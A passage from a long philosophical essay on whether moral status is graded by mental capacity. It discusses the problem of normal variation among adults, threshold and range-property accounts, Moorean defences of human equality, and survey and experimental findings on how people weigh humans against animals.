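Someone who accepts a lower status for these humans can avoid the dilemma by relying on actual capacities alone. McMahan considers weaker protection for them an acceptable consequence, and Kagan thinks every alternative has worse implications. The dilemma therefore makes it harder to rank all animals far below us while keeping humans like Ben close to the top, but it does not refute the graded view.

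Lloyd avoids it by giving equal status to every being with sentience or agency. This leaves anencephalic infants without standing, which he thinks fewer people will mind. It also permits helping Ada before Ben when she has more to lose. Lloyd finds this much less objectionable than giving Ben's equally strong interests less weight. He also suggests that a unitarian who is not a consequentialist could ignore differences in stakes below some fixed size.

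That works well enough for toothaches but less well for deaths. If a toothache harms Ada by 12 units, Ben by 10 and a cockroach by 1, a unitarian who ignores differences below 5 will favour Ada over the cockroach but not over Ben. In the earlier examples, though, Ada would lose 400 units by dying, Ben 200 and a chimpanzee 250. A limit high enough to ignore the difference between Ada and Ben would also ignore the smaller difference between Ada and the chimpanzee, so a rescuer who could save only Ada or the chimpanzee would have no reason to choose Ada.

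## Whether grading would extend to ordinary adults

McMahan and Kagan rank humans like Ben below normal adults because their mental capacities are more limited. But normal adults also differ in memory, foresight, self-control and skill at moral reasoning. If having less of these capacities lowers Ben's status, having more of them should raise some adults above others. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. This objection probably does the most to make the graded view unwelcome, because it puts nearly everyone's status in doubt.

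In *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, Arneson (1999) illustrates the problem by imagining a moral code that ranks tall people above short ones and makes everyone over six feet a first-class citizen. The code is consistent, but if height is what matters, it is unclear why someone seven feet tall ranks no higher than someone barely over six feet.

### The steps of the objection

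1. Having some capacity, such as rationality, is what gives a person moral status.
2. Ordinary adults have this capacity to different degrees.
3. If having a capacity gives someone status, having more of it gives them more status, unless something prevents this.
4. Nothing prevents it among ordinary adults.
5. So ordinary adults differ in moral status.

Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, makes a similar argument and borrows Arneson's phrase "pressure of reason" for the move from more capacity to more status. Kirby quotes the philosopher Louis Pojman, who thought that if reason is what makes people valuable, those with more of it must be more valuable. This is only a presumption, but Kagan needs it to rank people above animals, so he cannot drop it when he compares two people. He has to explain what prevents extra capacity from raising status among ordinary adults.

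The objection is also a problem for anyone who thinks that humans outrank animals because of their superior minds, whatever they believe about Ben. Unitarians escape it, since they hold that no difference in capacity affects status. But Arneson points out that equal consideration of interests can also produce an elite. A creative genius may have richer interests than an average person, just as a human has richer interests than a baboon. How much this matters depends on what makes a life good. If only pleasure does, the genius may have no advantage. If the highest intellectual achievements far outweigh everything else, most people's interests will count for little beside those of a few. The same worry applies to Frey, because he bases the value of a life on its richness, and ordinary lives are not equally rich.

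McMahan's 1996 account of misfortune also gives strange results among ordinary adults. Arneson imagines three of them. The first is poor and has little intelligence or charm. The second is poor but has plenty of both. The third was born rich with extraordinary gifts, but an accident has reduced those gifts to an ordinary level. Suppose they can expect 30, 80 and 80 units of good in their lives, while their native gifts could have brought them 35, 90 and 160. On McMahan's account, misfortune depends on how far people fall short of what they could have had, so the third person is the most unfortunate. Justice might then require taxing the other two to compensate her, which Arneson calls "crazy, or at least highly counterintuitive".

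### Points inside a circle

The standard way to block the objection is to treat equal status as a range property. Rawls's example is the property of being inside a circle, which all points inside the circle have equally. He thought that people are entitled to equal justice if they have at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, which is roughly a plan of life, and that having more than the minimum makes no difference.

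Suppose Ada scores 90 on some measure of these capacities, and Dan, an ordinary adult with less foresight, scores 80. If the minimum for equal status is 60, Ada and Dan are equals. Ben, who scores 10, would need some other basis for equal status.

Rawls's circle analogy shows how people who differ in capacity could have equal status, but it gives no reason to think they do. We could just as well measure how far each point is from the centre. Arneson objects that Rawls never explains why differences above the minimum should be irrelevant, or says where the minimum is. The sense of justice itself varies a good deal, since some people care more about fairness than others, and some are better at working out what it requires.

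Some philosophers have therefore looked for a capacity that people either have or lack. Kirby calls this a bare property and gives the example of having any length at all, which needs no cut-off, unlike being more than ten metres long. Thomas Christiano proposes the ability to reflect on the norms that govern one's beliefs and actions, and George Sher proposes being a conscious subject. Christiano's account seems to draw the line in a natural place, where a mind first becomes able to reflect on norms at all. Kirby replies that some people reflect on norms better than others. If this ability gives people a right not to be used merely as tools, we still need to know why a greater ability does not give them a stronger right.

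Arneson imagines a creature that makes only three choices in its life, one per decade, each time deciding to have lunch. It has the capacity to set ends, but few people would treat it as the equal of a normal adult. People seem to value the ability to choose sensible ends at a reasonable pace after weighing complicated considerations, and this ability comes in degrees.

He raises a similar difficulty for Harry Frankfurt, who thought that persons are distinguished by having desires about which of their own desires should move them. His example is two kinds of deer that are alike except that one kind, when in heat, briefly wants to be rid of its usual desire to graze. That passing wish would hardly make those deer persons.

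A Kantian might say that what matters is trying to do right, which people can do equally well whatever their intelligence. Arneson replies that the ability to try probably varies too, since upbringing and temperament make trying easier for some people than for others.

Kirby thinks a version of this idea might still work if it concerned how fully people use their abilities. Herbert Spiegelberg, an early writer on the problem, suggested that the moral value of an effort depends on what share of their ability a person puts into it. If Ada could do 100 units of good and does 50, and Dan could do 20 and does 10, each has done half of what they could. They also have the same opportunity to do better or worse by this measure.

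Kirby offers this only as a promising line of thought. It could include some humans with radical cognitive disabilities, because anyone who can do even a little good, perhaps by comforting someone who is sad, would have the same opportunity as Ada. But someone who could do no good of this kind would have no ability to use. Kirby assumes that animals are in this position, but that is not obvious if comforting someone is enough.

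### Where to draw the line

Even if we knew why differences above the line do not matter, we would still have to decide where to draw it. If the line is at 60, someone at 59 lacks the status that someone at 60 has, although their minds are almost alike. Yet the much larger difference between Dan at 80 and Ada at 90 does not affect their status. The gap in protection between people on either side of the line may be enormous. McMahan has called the threshold for respect "not so much a line as a chasm", in a passage that Floris and Timmer quote in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*.

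The usual reply is that the threshold is vague, not arbitrary. No exact height separates short people from tall ones, but some people are clearly tall. A three-year-old is obviously too young to vote and a thirty-year-old is old enough, and we might narrow the doubtful range to between 16 and 21. Anyone whose capacities fall in the doubtful range for moral status could then get the benefit of the doubt.

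Floris and Timmer give two reasons why this is not enough. First, a vague range has edges of its own. If it runs from 55 to 65, someone at 55 gets the benefit of the doubt and someone at 54 does not. A defender might say that these edges are vague as well, but the range must stop somewhere or it will spread over the whole scale. Second, vagueness is harmless in a parent's instruction to come in when it gets dark, but it is hard to accept in a rule about who may be killed for the benefit of others.

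Arneson considers making the doubtful range wide, so that the difference between those below it and those above it is plainly important. This makes the line look less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that differences above the range are unimportant. Someone could still say that the wisest saint outranks the most brutish villain by as much as a person who only just qualifies outranks someone who only just fails. Arneson finds no satisfactory explanation of why this would be a mistake.

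Floris and Timmer argue that neither nature nor convention can explain a sharp threshold for full moral status. Water freezes at a particular temperature because of its molecular structure, and students pass an exam at a particular mark because the examiners chose it. But no law of nature determines how much reasoning ability someone needs for full moral status, and a convention could simply reflect a society's prejudices.

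They conclude that any threshold for status is arbitrary, but that theories of status need one. They therefore propose that crossing the threshold should make only a moderate difference to a being's status, and that large differences in status should come mainly from large differences in capacities.

Floris and Timmer apply this to a dolphin with a capacity of 4, a three-year-old child with 6 and an adult with 10, and set the threshold for being a person at 5. The table also includes a mouse, and some of its figures for status are invented.

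| | Capacity | Status with a large jump at 5 | Status with a small jump, persons equal | Status with a small jump, persons unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dolphin | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Child | 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Adult | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

If the jump is large, the child and the adult are equals and both rank far above the dolphin, but a great deal then depends on an arbitrary line. If the jump is small, the child ranks only moderately above the dolphin. We can then keep the adult equal to the child, and so only moderately above the dolphin, or rank the adult far above the dolphin, and so well above the child. Floris and Timmer conclude that there is no principled way to combine the equality of persons with their superiority over animals. They keep equality, since hardly anyone would give it up.

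The argument is convincing for animals close to the threshold, but its general conclusion is too strong. A mouse is far below the threshold, so even if moral worth jumps only slightly there, persons can be equal to one another and still count for several times as much as a mouse.

Humans with radical cognitive disabilities would still rank below other people on this proposal. Someone with the dolphin's capacity would have a status of 4 when Ada had 6, a much smaller gap than the one between 4 and 10. But someone with the mouse's capacity would have a status of only 1.

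### Kagan's two replies

Kagan's simpler reply is that we may reasonably ignore the differences among ordinary adults because they are so small. The difference between Ada's mind and Dan's is trivial compared with the difference between a fly's and a person's. This reply mostly satisfies Kagan, but he knows that many people will object to even a small difference in status between ordinary adults. Ouyang is one of them, and rejects the reply because it asks people only to act as if they were equal.

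A very small difference in status could also decide a close case. Suppose Ada has a status of 1 and Dan 0.99, and each would lose 400 units of good by dying. A doctor who can save only one, and who weights each loss by status, would compare 400 with 396 and choose Ada. Kagan would tell the doctor to ignore the difference, but if the difference is real, it is unclear why she should when nothing else distinguishes the patients.

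Kagan's more ambitious reply relies on practical realism, his view that moral rules have to suit people's limited knowledge and motivation. A rule against harming innocent people sometimes forbids an act that would do slightly more good, but people do better by following it than by calculating each time. Similarly, a rule that gave every small difference in capacity its own level of status would lead to constant mistakes. Kagan expects half a dozen levels, and even if there were two or three times as many, he thinks it very unlikely that ordinary adults would occupy more than one. On this view Ada and Dan actually have the same status, so nobody has to pretend that they do.

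Kagan accepts that how many levels there should be is partly an empirical question. If people were very bad at judging capacities, the best rules might recognise only one level, in which case unitarianism would be true. He thinks we are better at it than that, because we can at least tell persons from most animals.

Kagan also appeals to practical realism to explain why humans who fall just short of being persons might get full status. Their protection would then depend partly on how hard it is for others to judge their minds. If a new brain scan made such judgements easy and reliable, the best rules might give some of them a lower status, although nothing about them had changed.

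Ouyang makes a related objection by imagining aliens who can reliably distinguish more than 100,000 levels of status. An alien meets two ordinary men, Peter and Luka, and sees that Peter's capacities are slightly greater. The best rules for humans give both men a status of 1, but the best rules for aliens give Peter 1.1. Suppose a doctor can save only one of them, and that Luka would lose 1.05 units of good by dying and Peter would lose 1. The doctor should save Luka under the human rules, because he would lose more, but Peter under the alien rules, because his loss would count as 1.1. If both sets of rules are true, each man seems to have two statuses at once, which Ouyang finds implausible.

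Kagan might reply that each set of rules applies to a different kind of agent, so a human doctor should save Luka and an alien doctor should save Peter. This is consistent, but it makes status seem less like a fact about Peter and more like a fact about whoever is judging him, which is strange for a theory that began with what individuals themselves are like.

Ouyang adds that humans may one day become as discerning as the aliens. The best rules for our descendants might then rank ordinary adults, so practical realism would only have postponed the problem. People with such abilities might no longer mind being ranked, but Ouyang sees no good evidence for this.

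### Carter and Waldron

In *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, Carter (2011) argues that respecting people means treating them as "opaque" and paying attention only to their outward features as agents. Once it is clear that Ada and Dan are both agents, an official who respects them does not test which of them reasons better before deciding what rights they have.

Kirby takes the purpose of this proposal to be protecting agency itself. People praise, blame and resent one another as agents, and if we looked too closely at the capacities behind someone's choices, we might explain those choices away. Kirby doubts this. In the common law, a defence of provocation could reduce murder to manslaughter. The court considered how far the killer had lost self-control and still held the killer responsible, though less so. Kirby also asks why everyone should be owed opacity to the same degree. If opacity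 is meant to protect agency, perhaps we have a stronger duty to protect people who have more agency.

Critics have also complained that Carter's view would rule out many normal assessments of people's abilities, such as those teachers and employers make all the time. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, replies by distinguishing two versions of the view. One requires opacity only from the state towards its citizens. The other requires individuals to ignore differences in one another's basic capacities for agency, and requires the state to also ignore some less basic differences. An employer could then test an applicant's arithmetic without ranking her as a person.

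Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, adds that we can have moral reasons to focus on a range property without denying the differences beneath it. He thinks society does, and should, construct status on the basis of the range property. This is a sensible way for a state to treat Ada and Dan, but a rule against comparing them does not show that there is nothing to compare. The rule also gives Ben little help, because only people with a minimum of agency are owed opacity, and someone would have to examine Ben's capacities to find out whether he has it.

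According to The New York Review of Books, Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher who defends basic equality, uses "continuous equality" for the claim that humans do not differ from one another in fundamental worth, and "distinctive equality" for the claim that humans differ from animals in fundamental worth. These are close to the two beliefs that Floris and Timmer think we cannot reconcile.

Kirby discusses the examples from Hobbes and Locke that Waldron uses to defend range properties. For Hobbes, people differ in strength, but each is still a deadly threat that others cannot safely dismiss. For Locke, people differ in how well they reason, but they can all come to know God through abstract thought. These examples improve on Rawls because they explain why the line is where it is. It is obvious, for instance, why a person too weak to threaten anyone would be outside Hobbes's range. But some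 threats deserve more attention than others, so Kirby thinks the original difficulty returns. He takes Waldron's main defence of equality to be religious, so it will not persuade readers who do not share the belief.

### The case for denying equality

Some philosophers accept that ordinary adults are not moral equals. According to UWM's *Are we truly equal?*, one of them, Stan Husi, would always save Gandhi from a sinking ship before Hitler, and he takes this as one reason to deny that people have equal worth. The reason is weak, because someone who believes that all persons start as equals can still think that Hitler forfeited his claim to be rescued. Arneson makes the relevant distinction between the worth people earn by their conduct and the worth they have simply as persons.

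Husi's better argument is that equality would be an astonishing coincidence. If status depends on reasoning, empathy and self-control, Ada and Dan are equals only if their differences balance out exactly, for example if Dan's greater empathy makes up for his weaker reasoning. The differences between every other pair of people would have to balance out too. This is a strong argument against the view that status rises with capacity, but it has no force against a range property, if someone can justify one.

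Denying equality need not mean denying people's rights. Kirby cites Husi and Uwe Steinhoff for the view that many of the rights we call egalitarian do not depend on equality. Dan has a right not to be tortured because of what torture would do to him, however he compares with Ada. Steinhoff also argues that equal rights would guarantee very little. If everyone's only right were to enslave those they defeated, people would have equal rights, but their society would be brutal.

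If this is correct, unequal status would be less alarming than it sounds for Dan, and also for Ben, whose right not to be tortured could rest on the same ground. But some decisions require comparing people, such as whom to rescue or whose pain to relieve first, and in those cases a lower status could still leave Dan or Ben much worse off.

Arneson does not deny that people are equals, but he finds no satisfactory basis for the belief. He considers treating equality as a working rule, because we are poor judges of other people's capacities and prejudice makes us worse, so governments in particular do better not to rank their citizens. This resembles Kagan's practical realism, except that equality would be a guide to applying deeper principles rather than a moral truth in its own right.

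Arneson doubts that this is all most people mean by equality. The American legal principle of equal protection covers people with severe cognitive disabilities or dementia, even though their capacities are often clearly reduced. So our ignorance of one another's minds cannot be the whole reason for treating people as equals.

He also wonders whether philosophers have concentrated too much on the intellect. Part of what we value in people may be their capacity for love, friendliness and sympathy, which a brilliant but ruthless alien would lack. Some humans with radical cognitive disabilities are very affectionate, so counting these capacities would improve their position. But people vary in warmth as much as in intelligence.

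The dispute continued in July 2026, when Rogers (2026) gave a conference talk on why people are moral equals. Rogers argues that the case for hierarchy is more pressing than egalitarians concede, and that existing accounts cannot explain why a threshold should matter. Some egalitarians respond by treating equality as a basic commitment, which they justify by the evils of denying it. Rogers objects that those evils depend on circumstances, so this defence does not show that hierarchy is wrong in principle. He also thinks the defence leaves unclear what people are committing themselves to.

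Rogers proposes to base equality on the badness of social alienation instead. Ben might qualify more easily on this basis than on Rawls's or Carter's, because a person does not need a plan of life to suffer from being excluded. But a dog can too, so an account that includes Ben for this reason may have trouble keeping all humans above all animals.

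## How much weight the belief in human equality can bear

Rogers objects to egalitarians who treat equality as a basic commitment, but many people are more certain that humans are equal than of any philosophical claim about capacities. They might keep the belief even if nobody can explain what makes it true. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on where the belief comes from and exactly what people believe.

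### How many people reject the graded view

Philosophers who discuss the graded view tend to assume that most of their colleagues reject it. They are probably right, but there seems to be no survey of philosophers on the question. Two surveys of bioethicists come closest. Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024), in *Bioethicists Today*, surveyed 824 in the United States, and Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024), in *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, compared the results with those of their own survey of 200 researchers. In the American survey, 70 per cent thought it permissible to trade off human welfare against animal welfare, and the median respondent would accept 14 chimpanzee deaths to prevent one human death. In the other survey, only 13.5 per cent thought it wrong to use any animals in biomedical research, though 52 per cent opposed using great apes.

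Many bioethicists are therefore the kind of people Frey addresses, but Räsänen and colleagues don't report what these bioethicists would say about Ben. If 14 chimpanzees may die for one human because a human mind is so much richer, the number should fall sharply when the human is Ben. If it stayed at 14, the richness of human minds could not be the whole reason.

The claim that most ethicists reject the graded view therefore rests on what people in the field say about one another, and they disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy predicts that most thoughtful people would abhor the view's practical implications. Brison, in *Valuing the Lives of People with Profound Intellectual Disabilities*, attributes the denial of equal status only to "some prominent contemporary ethicists", including Singer and McMahan. But according to *Moral judgment of genetic technologies*, a paper about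 a questionnaire for German speakers, most ethicists would rank some animals above a person with dementia.

These impressions conflict less if we separate the practices the graded view might allow from the theory behind it. Hardly anyone wants researchers to use Ben as they use monkeys. Yet the theory that moral status depends only on an individual's own properties is so common that Curtis and Vehmas, who reject it, call it "the standard account" in *A Moorean Argument for the Full Moral Status*. *Debate*, a paper on resuscitating extremely premature infants, likewise treats the view that status rests on some higher capacity, such as self-consciousness, as the general one.

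A person can accept this theory and still oppose the practices. A vegan, for example, could refuse to eat either pigs or humans with similar minds. But she could not say that farming those humans would be worse than farming pigs. Curtis and Vehmas think nearly everyone, including most vegetarians, believes it would be worse.

They ask readers to imagine human steaks at a supermarket counter. People would be horrified whether the meat came from an ordinary adult, a newborn or someone with a profound intellectual disability. But people would also be horrified if it came from someone who had died of old age. So some of the horror is about how we treat human bodies, and is weak evidence of how wrong it is to kill.

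### The Moorean argument

The philosopher G. E. Moore offered to prove that there are things outside the mind by holding up one hand and then the other. Curtis and Vehmas follow William Lycan in taking this as a reply to sceptics, who argue roughly as follows:

1. If you know that you have hands, you know that every possibility incompatible with your knowing this is false.
2. You do not know that, because you cannot rule out that there is no external world.
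3. So you do not know that you have hands.

Moore is surer that he knows he has hands than of the sceptic's premises, so he can reject the sceptic's argument without finding the mistake in it. Curtis and Vehmas think we are in the same position about moral status. They are surer that humans are equals and rank above all other animals than they are that status depends only on an individual's own properties. So they reject that theory of status without saying where it goes wrong or what should replace it.

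Suppose Ruth considers three claims separately, before noticing that they cannot all be true. She is 95 per cent confident that humans outrank animals, and 85 and 99 per cent confident in the other two claims. If we treat these judgements as independent, the chance that all three claims are true is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.99, or about 80 per cent. Once she notices the conflict, she must rule that possibility out. Humans outrank animals in about 15 of the remaining 20 percentage points, so her confidence in that claim should fall to 75 per cent.

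| | Ruth before | Ruth after | Sam before | Sam after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every human outranks every animal | 95% | 75% | 85% | 25% |
| Status depends only on one's own mental capacities | 85% | 25% | 95% | 75% |
| Some humans have minds no greater than some animals' | 99% | 95% | 99% | 95% |

Ruth rejects the theory about capacities, as Curtis and Vehmas do. But she is less sure than before that every human outranks every animal, so she can't ignore the problem. Sam reasons the same way from slightly different starting points and ends up close to the graded view. Curtis and Vehmas could say that their confidence already takes the conflict into account, but Sam will then want to know what supports that confidence.

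Curtis and Vehmas suggest that the belief in human equality may be what Wittgenstein called a hinge, a belief so central that we cannot question it without questioning everything that depends on it. In particular, they think the concept of a human being may include the idea that humans are not for eating. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that Singer and McMahan gave up the belief in equality and went on making moral judgements, most of them familiar. Curtis and Vehmas would answer that such judgements have lost touch with something important in moral thinking, but they admit that they only hint at an argument for this.

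Roberts (2016), in *Having hands and moral status*, replies that Moore's strategy works better against scepticism than in ethics. Sceptics usually attack our reasons for believing anything at all, and offer no rival view that we have more reason to accept. A theory of moral status does come with reasons in its favour, and any good theory might give us enough reason to abandon the belief in human equality. Curtis and Vehmas (2016), in *The Moorean Argument for the Full Moral Status*, answer that the sceptic does defend a rival claim, that we don't know we have hands. They concede that their first paper obscured this by confusing having hands with knowing that one has them.

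Their answer is correct about Moore, but Roberts still has a point. Few of our beliefs support the sceptic's premises as strongly as ordinary experience supports the belief that we have hands. But the theory about capacities has support from other moral convictions, such as that an intelligent alien would matter as much as we do, so the gap in confidence is likely to be much smaller in ethics.

Roberts also objects that someone who believed in ghosts could use the strategy to dismiss explanations from optics and psychology. Curtis and Vehmas reply that such empirical evidence can undermine a firm belief, and that their strategy protects beliefs only from philosophical theories. Roberts thinks they are too pessimistic about finding a good account of equality, and suggests basing status on interests. They answer that this would give a lower status to humans who cannot enjoy the full range of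 human happiness. They seem right about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Lachlan (2016) as another philosopher who rejects this use of Moore's argument.

A more worrying objection is that a slave owner could have argued the same way, since many people were once sure that slavery was permissible. Curtis and Vehmas reply that this belief rested on factual errors, such as the belief that black people were less intelligent, and that evidence exposed those errors without help from philosophy. They say nobody has found such an error behind the belief in human equality. Other repugnant beliefs, such as that homosexuality is wrong, would need separate treatment.

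This makes slavery too easy a case. A slave owner could have accepted the evidence about intelligence and stayed just as sure of his right to own people. Even if one group had turned out to be less intelligent on average, slavery would still have been wrong, as Singer's account of equality implies. Another reason to distrust the slave owner's belief is that it served his interests so well. Curtis and Vehmas's belief that Ben is Ada's equal is less suspect in this way, because if it is true, people have to support him and may not use him. But they also believe that both of them outrank every animal, which is very convenient for people, and Ouyang's worry about the bias of the powerful applies to that belief.

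### Firm convictions and reflective equilibrium

Most moral philosophers use a method called reflective equilibrium. They compare their judgements about particular cases with general principles and, where the two conflict, revise whichever seems less secure until they are consistent. Any judgement may have to change, but each one has some initial weight. The method does not lead everyone to the same conclusions, because people start with different judgements and hold them with different degrees of confidence.

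Frey kept his belief in animal research and reluctantly gave up full protection for every human. Kittay does the reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she denies that any argument should persuade us to abandon the conviction that it would be terribly wrong to perform painful and dangerous experiments on a human who cannot consent and could not benefit.

But this conviction is about a particular practice, and McMahan can largely share it because he wants to keep the present standard for causing pain to humans. Someone could be as certain as Kittay about such experiments and still wonder whether killing Ben painlessly would be as wrong as killing Ada.

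McMahan thinks we must examine even firm convictions about moral status, especially when they conflict with others we hold just as deeply. He therefore revises the belief that Ben has full protection from killing, but he keeps the belief that all persons are equal, which he has to stipulate. Kittay could ask why he may stipulate equality among persons when she may not stipulate it among humans. McMahan might say that the equality of persons conflicts with nothing else he believes. But the problem of normal variation makes that equality hard to reconcile with his view that capacities give people their worth.

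Singer gives such convictions no special authority. As Curtis and Vehmas summarise it, his *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) argues that our shared evolutionary heritage gave us shared intuitions about right and wrong. Since evolution would have produced these intuitions whether or not they were true, Singer thinks they should carry little weight when we choose a moral theory.

Curtis and Vehmas object that this would discredit all our ordinary moral beliefs, and that moral theory cannot begin without some of them. They add that Singer often appeals to intuitions himself, as McMahan and others have noticed. Singer can partly answer this, because when he asked whether experimenters would use an orphaned infant, he could have been exposing an inconsistency in their beliefs without relying on them himself. But he still needs some moral starting point, such as the belief that suffering is bad, and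 evolution presumably shaped our attitude to suffering too.

A better argument would cast doubt on the ranking of humans above animals without discrediting our other moral beliefs, but Curtis and Vehmas say nobody has produced one. An obvious candidate appeals to the human tendency to favour one's own group, which might explain why we put humans first without explaining why we think cruelty is wrong. However, this argument would also cast doubt on special duties to relatives, which most people accept and which McMahan uses to explain part of Ben's protection.

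We may be able to make these beliefs consistent while giving up less. The answers McMahan's students gave about the squirrel suggest that capacities such as self-consciousness are enough to give someone a high status, but not that they are necessary for it. Curtis and Vehmas agree that capacities can raise a being's status, so they can accept the students' answers and still deny that Ben ranks lower. They then need another source for Ben's status. They have proposed elsewhere that he has it because the human community takes him in, but they admit that this would not cover a human outside any community.

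### What people choose in experiments

Curtis and Vehmas think nobody needs a study to know how people would react to human steaks, but psychologists have since tested something closer to the belief in human equality itself. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six online studies with 2,217 participants. In one, 250 Americans read about humans and chimpanzees with either lower or higher mental capacities. Those with lower capacities had no self-awareness and could not plan, while those with higher capacities had some language and could make basic plans. The researchers stressed that humans and chimpanzees at the same level had the same capacities, and that all of them could suffer equally. Participants then imagined two individuals with a fatal disease and only enough medicine for one.

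In a second study, 253 Americans made similar choices, but some of the humans and chimpanzees had ordinary human capacities or greater ones. The table gives that study's average figures for each kind of choice.

| Choice between A and B | Save A | Equally right | Save B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or chimpanzee, both with lower capacities | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Human with lower capacities or chimpanzee with higher | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
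| Human with higher capacities or human with lower | 32.4% | 67.2% | 0.4% |
| Second study: human or more capable chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |
| Second study: more capable human or less capable human | 51.4% | 47.4% | 1.2% |

Most participants put humans first even when the chimpanzee had the better mind. The researchers excluded 41 people from the first study for rating the chimpanzees' minds lower than those of equally capable humans, but including them did not change the pattern. Participants agreed much less about equality among humans. A third of them in the first study and half in the second would have saved the more capable human. So perhaps only part of the belief that Curtis and Vehmas describe is widespread, since many people who rank humans above animals may not think that all humans are equal.

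People favor humans over animals in decisions about harm as well as rescue. Across ten studies with 4,662 participants, Caviola (2020) found that people thought it more acceptable to harm a few animals to save more animals than to harm a few humans to save more humans. The difference persisted even when the animals could suffer more and think better than some humans. But opinions about animals' value vary widely. *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count*, an analysis of survey answers, found that many people gave each animal the same value as a human, while many others gave it no comparable value.

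Age also makes a difference. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) told 122 Americans and 185 Spaniards, including children aged six to ten, a story about magic snow that had made some people and monkeys clever and others much less so. Participants then chose which of two sinking boats to save. On a scale from −1 (always the person) to 1 (always the monkey), when the person and the monkey were equally unintelligent, American adults averaged −0.58 and American children 0.03. Spanish adults averaged −0.56 and Spanish children −0.22. Adults in both countries also tended to save a clever person over a less clever one, though Spanish adults preferred to save five less clever people rather than one clever person.

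Children may therefore learn to put humans first as they grow up. This does not show whether they are learning a prejudice or a moral truth, since children also have to learn much of morality.

Curtis and Vehmas accept that facts about how people come to hold a belief could undermine it, so these experiments could matter to their argument. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people favour humans mainly because of species membership, and speculate that this preference is a form of loyalty to one's own group. If people protect Ben only because he belongs to a certain biological species, the belief looks like a prejudice. But the experiments show only that people still favour humans when mental capacities are equal. People might do that because they are prejudiced or because there is a good reason to protect humans. To call their choices a prejudice, we have to assume there is no such reason.

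One of the 2022 studies tested whether people favour humans because typical members of the species can reason, which some philosophers have offered as a reason for doing so. The 559 participants chose between humans and other beings, which for some were imaginary aliens. Some of these participants read that a typical alien was as intelligent as a typical human, and others that it was no more intelligent than a monkey. About 55 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other put humans first, which was not a significant difference. So people do not seem to protect Ben because of what is typical of his species, although that could still be a good reason to protect him.

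It is also unclear how far these choices measure moral status. In other studies, many participants thought aliens should save their own kind before humans. This resembles loyalty to a family. Caviola and colleagues observe that parents can put their own children first without believing that those children have a higher status. Similarly, someone who would save Ada before Ben may think only that Ada has more to lose, as McMahan thinks the younger villager does.

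## Grounds for equal status other than individual capacity

Someone who is certain that Ben is Ada's equal still has to explain why. Reasoning and self-consciousness can't be the explanation, because Ben has too little of either. Most philosophers who try to explain it look beyond Ben's own mind, to his species, his parents or the community that cares for him. Others look for something in Ben himself that requires less than reasoning but that a dog still lacks. If any of these explanations works, the graded view's main premise is too narrow, because some humans could have full status without higher capacities, even if those capacities might be enough for it.

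### Belonging to a rational kind

On the most familiar account, Ben has full status because he is human and humans are normally rational. Bauer and Svolba, in *Justice at the Margins*, quote Carl Cohen, who defended animal research, as saying that the capacity for moral judgement "is not a test to be administered to human beings one by one". They also describe a New York court that reasoned this way in 2014, when it refused to grant a captive chimpanzee the right to freedom from unlawful detention on the ground that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. The court admitted that some humans are less able to bear these duties than others, but said that humans collectively have this ability.

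This account covers every human, even an anencephalic infant or an embryo. It ranks most animals lower, but it doesn't favour humans as such. If there were a species of rational Martians, a Martian who could never reason would have the same status as Ben, and the other Martians would have to respect them both.

McMahan denies that what typical humans can do could settle what we owe to Ben. He also thinks the argument misuses the idea of a nature. Ben isn't rational, but he is human because of something like his ancestry or genes. So even if rationality is typical of humans, that doesn't make it part of Ben's nature.

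McMahan argues that people would reject the same reasoning in another case. He supposes that the doctrine of original sin is true and that all humans deserve hell unless Jesus saves them. For some unexplained reason, God creates one woman without sin, in a society that has never heard of Jesus. If the nature of her kind determines how she should be treated, God ought to send her to hell with the rest. Most people would think that a just God would consider whether she herself was sinful.

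A defender of species norms could answer that punishment is a special case because it has to fit the individual. States protect all their citizens, including those who cannot obey the law or vote, so perhaps belonging to a kind can raise someone's status but never lower it. That would answer the case of the sinless woman, but it doesn't explain why other humans' abilities should raise Ben's status.

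In Lloyd's split-species case, a disability affects every A-human but only a few B-humans. The case is harder for this account than for Kagan's if the norm for a species is whatever most of its members can do. Lloyd points out that letting individuals also qualify through their own capacities doesn't help, because none of these disabled humans has the relevant capacities.

The best reply draws on an idea explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that rationality is characteristic of humans and would still be the norm if most or all of them lost it. On this view, the A-humans would be a rational kind whose members had all been unlucky. This is plausible for the first generation. But Lloyd makes the disability heritable, and after thousands of years in which no A-human had reasoned, it would be strange to call reasoning characteristic of them. If the norm eventually changed, an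 A-human born after the change would rank below an identical one born before it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with chimpanzees. Suppose gene therapy and interbreeding produced a separate species of rational Superchimps. A Superchimp with a cognitive disability might have the same capacities as an ordinary healthy chimpanzee, but on this account it would have a much higher status.

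Some defenders appeal to the idea that Ben has suffered a misfortune and a mouse has not. Bauer and Svolba consider the principle that people may not use anyone in a way that would have been wrong if the misfortune had never happened. They reject it because a researcher could agree that Ben had been very unlucky and still suggest making the best of a bad situation by testing drugs on him. They argue that if that suggestion is appalling, it is because we already believe Ben has rights.

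### Ties of birth

T. M. Scanlon thinks that acting rightly means following principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Ben cannot understand a principle, so he cannot reject one. But Scanlon holds that the fact that Ben was born to humans gives other humans a strong reason to grant him the same status as anyone else. We should therefore ask what Ben could reasonably reject if he understood the question. A trustee could object on his behalf, since Ben has reason to want whatever any human has reason to want, provided he can benefit from it.

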